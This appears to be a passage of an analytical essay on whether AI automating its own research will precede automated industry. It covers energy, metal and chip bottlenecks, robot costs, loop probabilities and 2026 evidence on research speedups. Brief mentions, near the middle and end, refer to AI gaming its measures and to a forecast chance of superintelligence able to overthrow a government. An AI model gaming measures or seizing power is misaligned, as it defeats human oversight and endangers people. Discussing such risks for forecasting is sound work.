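Binder expects oil to be the only resource that truly runs short. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Coal could last far longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. If plants run day and night, replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 17, while solar panels with four hours of battery storage would lengthen it to about 18. Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, so the solar figure is too optimistic for present technology.

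Better designs could let solar power grow faster. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes thin solar panels built to last one year instead of 25. With storage and 1,000 kilometers of power lines, such a system could generate as much energy in about ten days as it took to make. The system and the factories that make its parts could together double in weeks. The design relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, so it is better evidence about physical limits than about growth in the next few years.

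Sunlight could supply far more energy than people use today, but a fast-growing economy might reach that limit soon. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If machines could turn 5% of that sunlight into useful energy, supply could grow about 250-fold, or eight doublings. An economy that doubled every year without becoming more energy-efficient would reach that limit in eight years.

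Metals look less restrictive. Mining is about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would have little effect on growth. Copper is one of the harder cases. In an economy ten times as large, miners would have to use ore with about 0.15% copper, compared with about 0.5% today. They would need roughly three times as much equipment per ton of copper. Aluminum can replace copper in most electrical uses, although the parts are bulkier.

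In a discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one participant argued that raw materials have never stopped growth before, because more workers and machines can gather more of them. The historical record supports this for slow growth, but it is weaker evidence about an economy that has to double its mining output every year.

### Chips and construction time

Delays can limit growth even when materials are plentiful. Binder gives a simple formula for an economy in which each unit of capital produces a units of new capital a year, and each new unit takes T years to come into use:

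g = a × e^(−gT)

Suppose the waiting time T is half a year. If a is 1, growth is 70% a year, compared with 100% if there were no wait. If a rises to 10, growth rises less than fourfold, to about 265%. Faster machines help less and less as the waiting time increasingly limits growth.

At the growth rates Binder considers most likely with present methods, delays are a smaller obstacle. If building materials were tied up for an average of two years before the buildings came into use, the doubling time would rise from 11 months to 17. The economy would compensate by starting more buildings at once, but it could not do this if each project had to wait for a machine that only the previous one could make.

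A commenter on Binder's work argued that advanced chip production could become the main bottleneck because it is very complex and has long lead times, which extra spending might not overcome. Binder replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's capital, so the industry could expand early to make up for its delays. He conceded that the calculation might miss a bottleneck within a larger industry category.

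The objection is stronger for AI research than for the economy in general. Robots that assemble cars may be able to use older kinds of chip, which factories can make without the most advanced lithography. Rapidly increasing the number of AI researchers requires the best chips available, and making those requires ASML's most advanced machines. An economy could therefore double its steel, power and robots every year or two while its supply of advanced chips grew more slowly.

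### Regulation and the jobs left to people

Governments could also slow the process by refusing permits or restricting robots. Binder argues that a complete halt would be hard to maintain, because any country that allowed automation would become much richer and militarily stronger than its rivals. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are less sure. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), they review nine objections to explosive growth and find most unlikely to be decisive, but leave open how much regulation and physical bottlenecks would slow it. Binder's argument also assumes that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. That assumption is weakest for advanced chips, which come from a few companies and are already subject to export controls.

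Jobs that people still have to do could also limit growth. Binder replies that if machines could do 19 tasks in 20, workers could move to the remaining tasks, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of people. This holds even if doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another, but it assumes that former office workers can learn the remaining jobs. If those jobs involved maintaining lithography machines, the shortage would come much earlier.

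### The robots of 2026

According to Binder in August 2026, robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models could control robot arms and fly drones. None of these demonstrations comes close to building a power plant or keeping a chip factory running. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical work to be harder to automate than office work because it is more varied and training data is expensive to collect.

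Binder thinks the missing part is intelligence rather than hardware. Industrial arms have exceeded human strength and precision for more than half a century. People began using remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material in the late 1940s, and later used them to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Machines can therefore do skilled work when a competent person controls them. But people have mostly used remote control where nobody could work in person, so these examples do not show that machines can do every job on a building site quickly and cheaply.

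The price of robots is a weaker objection. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. A $30,000 robot that did the work of a $30-an-hour worker 24 hours a day would pay for itself in six weeks. Binder's technical account puts the price of current humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but even a $300,000 robot would pay for itself in about 14 months if it could do the same work.

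Building up a large number of robots would take longer. Manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by mid-2025. Binder cites an Epoch AI estimate that they could make 5 to 15 million a year by 2030 if demand surged. In his own simulation, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year after machines become able to do all the work.

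## Would automated researchers soon automate industry, or must industry come first?

An industry that builds itself needs machines that can do almost every physical job, and nobody has made such machines yet. Forecasters who expect them within a few decades disagree about what will come before them. Some think AI will take over AI research and then invent these machines. Others think AI will spread through ordinary jobs first, and revenue from that work will pay for the chips needed for further progress.

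### The research-first account

Benjamin Todd describes both positions in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In the research-first version, ten million AI researchers in a data center improve their own software while daily life looks much as it does today. Less than a year later, there are 300 million AIs, all smarter than people, and their owners put them to work on chips, robots, science and then the rest of the economy. Todd cites *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the scenario *AI 2027* as examples of this view. Much of the quantitative case for it comes from Davidson's simulations of software progress.

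AI research would be automated before industry only if it is easier to automate than most work, and there are good reasons to think it is. Researchers work on computers, they can measure many of their results, and no regulator requires a human to do the job. AI companies also understand the work and have detailed records of how their staff do it. Top researchers earn so much that replacing them would save money even if each AI were expensive to run. Reliability also matters less in research than in a job like surgery, because a hundred bad ideas do little harm if the next one is excellent, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time.

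The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that solving huge numbers of well-defined problems should be worth more in AI research than in mathematics, where AI has recently solved many famous problems. He accepts that AI is better at solving such problems than at asking new questions. But AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains a better model, while mathematicians want to understand their subject.

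An AI that is excellent at AI research would still have to produce AI that is good at other jobs. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, argues that improvements in learning methods usually carry over to other tasks. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to work for images and much else. Patel says today's AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but cannot edit his videos. He expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and thinks that would close most of the gap with people.

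Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replies that the hard part of AI research is turning a vague goal into a measure that an AI can't game. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, is also unconvinced. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large experiments. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the resulting models very different in kind.

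Robotics is probably the hardest test of Patel's claim. He cites a study he funded, which found that better data explains more of the progress in basic language-model training since 2019 than better network designs do. Most of the gain came from filtering existing text and generating artificial text, both of which automated researchers can do inside a data center. Robot developers have no comparable store of recorded physical work to filter. They would have to collect that data, simulate physical work well enough, or find methods that need much less data.

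### A temporary boom with a lasting effect

The research-first account doesn't strictly need a self-sustaining software loop. If AI does all the research and people still do all the production, growth probably booms and then fades. Trammell and Korinek point out that this result assumes production is never automated. Machines that can do all production work are possible in principle, and a research boom would bring them sooner, so a boom that would otherwise fade could become permanent.

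In the earlier example of such a boom, research effort became 100 times as large overnight. Suppose that fully automated production requires as much progress as 50 ordinary years would bring, at 2% a year. The boom would produce that progress in about six years, and technology would still be improving by more than 9% a year at that point. If automated production required 100 ordinary years' worth, the wait would be about 26 years, and the boom would nearly have faded by then.

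So even a research boom that can't sustain itself could lead to an industrial one. But in the example, new ideas are all that is needed to build the missing robots. If robots also need years of trials on real building sites, adding researchers would shorten the wait by less.

### The broad-automation account

Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil argued for the opposite order in Epoch AI's 2025 *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They accept that a software loop might have about even odds of sustaining itself if researchers' effort were the only input. But they think research also needs experimental data, which effort can only partly replace. Their evidence is that, of the software fields they compare, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each at three to four times a year. They concede that this pattern doesn't show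 how well one input replaces the other.

If experiments become the bottleneck, companies will need more chips. AI could help make them, but Barnett and Erdil argue that this would require AI throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in the industries that supply it. If so, AI would have to be used across much of the economy before research could accelerate for long.

Barnett and Erdil also argue that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could do most other jobs. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judge that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six of them, and for only one of the five most important. The others include tasks such as handling toxic materials or preparing tissue samples. They then asked a language model to sort the tasks of 12 research occupations and found a similar pattern. They conclude that AI will take over a large share of ordinary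 work before it takes over research.

The resulting sequence starts with more compute, which lets AI do more kinds of work. Companies sell that work widely, the revenue pays for more compute, and growth eventually accelerates. Waves of job losses would make the change obvious long before AI transformed science. The GATE model is the most detailed version of this sequence. According to 80,000 Hours, its default run starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks. In that run, output doubles within five years, by which time it is growing 20% a year, and after 15 years it is 30 times as large.

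The argument about job tasks is the weakest part, because it concerns research in general. A medical scientist has to handle samples, but an AI researcher works almost entirely on a computer. AI could therefore take over AI research, the only kind the software loop requires, while most other science still needed human hands. Barnett and Erdil reply that even AI research takes long-term planning and skilled computer use, and that these abilities would also let AI do many office jobs. They may be right about what AI could do, but companies could still choose to use it on research first.

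They also point out that programming tools have automated parts of research for decades without any dramatic acceleration. This is weak evidence against the research-first account, which predicts the same history if research tasks complement one another. Automating some of those tasks would then bring small gains until very few are left for people. Their essay also doesn't discuss a separate chip technology loop, in which AI improves chip designs without spreading through the rest of the economy.

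These objections do not refute the argument about compute. Whether it holds depends on how much progress AI can make with a fixed number of experiments, which nobody has measured at the scale of a leading company.

### Several loops at once

The accounts are easier to reconcile if several loops can run at the same time. Todd describes three, in which better algorithms supply more AI researchers, AI revenue pays for more chips, and robots build more robots. His chip loop differs from Forethought's because it depends on sales to customers. AI companies sell the work their chips do and spend the proceeds on more chips.

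Todd considers the chip loop better supported than the algorithm loop. Leading companies' compute has grown three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold, so they haven't yet run short of customers for what their chips produce. Some of that revenue growth may have come from better models rather than more compute.

He also describes a sequence that fits neither view. Compute becomes harder to expand after 2028 and progress slows, but AI revenue still sustains investment. Sometime in the 2030s, researchers remove the last obstacles and an algorithm loop begins, when the world already has many robots. Industry would have a head start, but automated research would still drive the fastest phase.

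Greenblatt's criticism of GATE suggests another intermediate case. AI that was faster or more capable than people might speed up every stage of chip supply, from design and machine building to factory construction. These gains would add up, so no stage would need a self-sustaining loop of its own. Compute might grow much faster than it does now while the rest of the economy changed little.

Leaving aside human obstacles, Forethought estimates the chance that each loop would produce accelerating progress by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. With all three loops running together, the estimate is about 90%. These figures are judgments, not the output of a model.

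If the three loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate progress would be about 96%. Forethought's estimate is lower, at 90%, mainly because the loops share weaknesses. For example, all three would be weaker if extra intelligence turned out to be of little use in research. The loops could also accelerate progress together even if none would alone, which on its own would raise the estimate.

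The odds for chip production are highest because robots that build more robots need only small improvements for growth to accelerate. Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill also write, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, that the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. But the chip production loop is also the slowest to start, so someone who accepts all these odds could still expect software to accelerate first, with an even chance that acceleration will fade before industry catches up.

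### Which numbers decide the order

Most of the disagreement is about four quantities: r for software, the need for experiments, the growth of compute and the time until capable robots exist. The table shows how the first three interact, using an original calculation from the standard idea production equation with λ at 0.6. Each entry is the time from the day AI takes over all AI research until effective compute is a thousand times as large. At the recent pace, that increase would take about three years.

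| r for software | Do experiments limit research? | Compute doubles every 10 months | Compute doubles every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | No | 4 months | 4 months |
| 0.5 | No | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 1.5 | Yes | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 0.5 | Yes | 4.3 years | 7.8 years |

Software efficiency doubles every six months before automation. If experiments don't limit research, full automation at first makes software progress eight times as fast, which is Davidson and Houlden's median estimate. If experiments do limit research, progress is only twice as fast, and after that the research input grows no faster than compute. The calculation ignores training time, which would probably lengthen the four months in the top row to about a year.

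Either a low r or a shortage of experiments is enough to lengthen the timeline from months to years. Compute growth makes no difference in the top row, because the boom is over before many new chips arrive. In the bottom row, slower compute growth adds three and a half years. This is why people who doubt the software loop pay so much attention to investment in chips, while people who believe in it can almost ignore that investment.

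To turn the top and bottom rows into full sequences, suppose that compute doubles every ten months in both, and that robotics companies would need four years to develop robots for general physical work without help from a research boom.

With the values in the top row, research comes first by a wide margin. AI research labor grows roughly a thousandfold in the first year, almost entirely because of software. Little changes outside the data centers. The new AIs then work on robots and chips, but they have to test designs in real factories. If that takes two years, capable robots appear in year three, only a year earlier than they would have otherwise.

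With the values in the bottom row, the robots arrive before research has completed its thousandfold gain. By year four, compute has grown 28-fold and software efficiency 23-fold, so builders have contributed slightly more than researchers. Such fast growth in compute has to be paid for, and AI's earnings from ordinary jobs provide the money. Robots then start to build chip factories and power plants, and research speeds up as the new chips come into use.

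The two sequences differ greatly in how much AI research labor exists after one year, but only slightly in when robots start work. In the first, the order would reverse only if capable robots were less than about a year away on the first day. In the second, even a moderate delay in robotics would let research complete its gain first. The order therefore depends on how long the software boom lasts compared with the wait for robots, and neither is known to within a factor of several.

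### What happened in 2026

The best evidence on research comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. If the effects of the different causes simply add together, Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before without that assistance.

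The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Even so, the result surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The speed-up supports the research-first account, since AI has sped up AI research substantially before taking over most ordinary jobs. But it doesn't settle the argument about compute. The manufacturing elasticity of 0.7 discussed earlier, which Barnett and Erdil also cite, would cap research at about six times its original pace, and a twofold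 speed-up is equally consistent with that cap and with no cap. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but a year is too short to rule one out.

Doubling the pace also doesn't make it self-sustaining. In September, before METR published its findings, the writer Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* implies a much smaller shortfall, since its threshold is about 1.7 times the productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers report. The gap between these estimates is larger than any change METR measured.

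Evidence on investment fits the broad-automation account better. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. These sales are paying for large amounts of compute. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects total capital spending on AI to pass $10 trillion by the end of the decade.

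However, the companies are spending some of this money on a research-first strategy. The same discussion with the chip analyst Dylan Patel describes companies shifting compute from serving customers to training. Naam's article reproduces a report that OpenAI's Noam Brown called automated AI research the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of models that sell. Wide deployment may supply the money without determining what AI automates next.

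Nothing comparable has happened to productivity or GDP. American labor productivity grew about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022 and hasn't clearly departed from that rate since. No large economy is growing at close to the 20% a year that GATE produces. The economy should look like this early on if research is automated before industry. Barnett and Erdil can reply that AI hasn't fully taken over research either, so the evidence doesn't yet contradict the order they predict.

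GDP is a poor test of the broad-automation account, because building data centers raises it before AI has made anyone more productive. A better test would be whether AI takes over a large share of ordinary office work before it can run AI research without people.

### Forecasts that moved

Patel has openly changed his mind about how soon AI will match human experts. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) was "moderately bearish in the short term", partly because AI companies were training so many skills one at a time, which he reasoned would be pointless if they were close to an AI that learned as people do. Earlier in 2026 he still thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. But that November he wrote that AI was at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers, and would match the best experts in every field by 2030.

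Erdil's forecast has also moved earlier, though by less. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (April 2025) described him and Tamay Besiroglu as expecting artificial general intelligence in 2045 or later. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. The two milestones may differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.

On November 27, Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil says they disagree mainly about how likely a software loop is to run for many orders of magnitude on fixed compute and data. He gives that a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to take over the whole research process in 2027, and he expects weaknesses such as its need for huge amounts of data to disappear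 quickly after that.

Kokotajlo and Erdil are closer than their headline dates suggest, because Kokotajlo's 2027 refers to AI research, while Erdil's 2040 refers to all work, including physical work. Erdil expects robots to do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027, which is still far from installing a lithography machine. A person could therefore hold both dates without contradiction.

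Other forecasts have also moved earlier. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which AI would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This is much earlier than the 2030s sequence in Todd's essay, though an extrapolation is not a considered forecast. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

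People with short AI timelines have had the better forecasting record recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Company leaders were the main exception, and events they expected in six months mostly took six to 18 months. But those forecasts were largely about what AI could do, so they are weak evidence about how fast anyone can build a chip factory.

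### Which milestone to watch

A single date for "transformative AI" hides the gap between when AI can do all AI research and when AI and robots can expand the supply of compute by themselves. In the first sequence above, that gap is at least two years, and building a new chip factory could add several more. Which date matters depends on what a person is preparing for.

For the safety of AI systems, automated research is a better milestone than automated industry. AI could become much more capable inside one company before unemployment or GDP changed noticeably, and the people responsible for oversight would have to be ready before then. Anthropic already has an early warning threshold for this risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it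 plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

That dispute is partly about measurement. AI can lead a quarter of a company's research tasks without speeding up the research by a quarter, because the remaining tasks may limit the overall pace. The rate of progress is therefore more informative than the share of tasks AI does, but harder for outsiders to observe.

An AI-run supply of compute is the more useful milestone for questions about economic growth, energy demand and industrial or military strength, because human builders would no longer limit how fast the stock of chips can grow. Governments can also observe it more easily, since construction sites are visible in satellite images and only a few companies make advanced chips. Relying on it for safety would be dangerous, though, because if the software loop is strong, AI research labor may already have grown a thousandfold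 by the time robots start building a chip factory.
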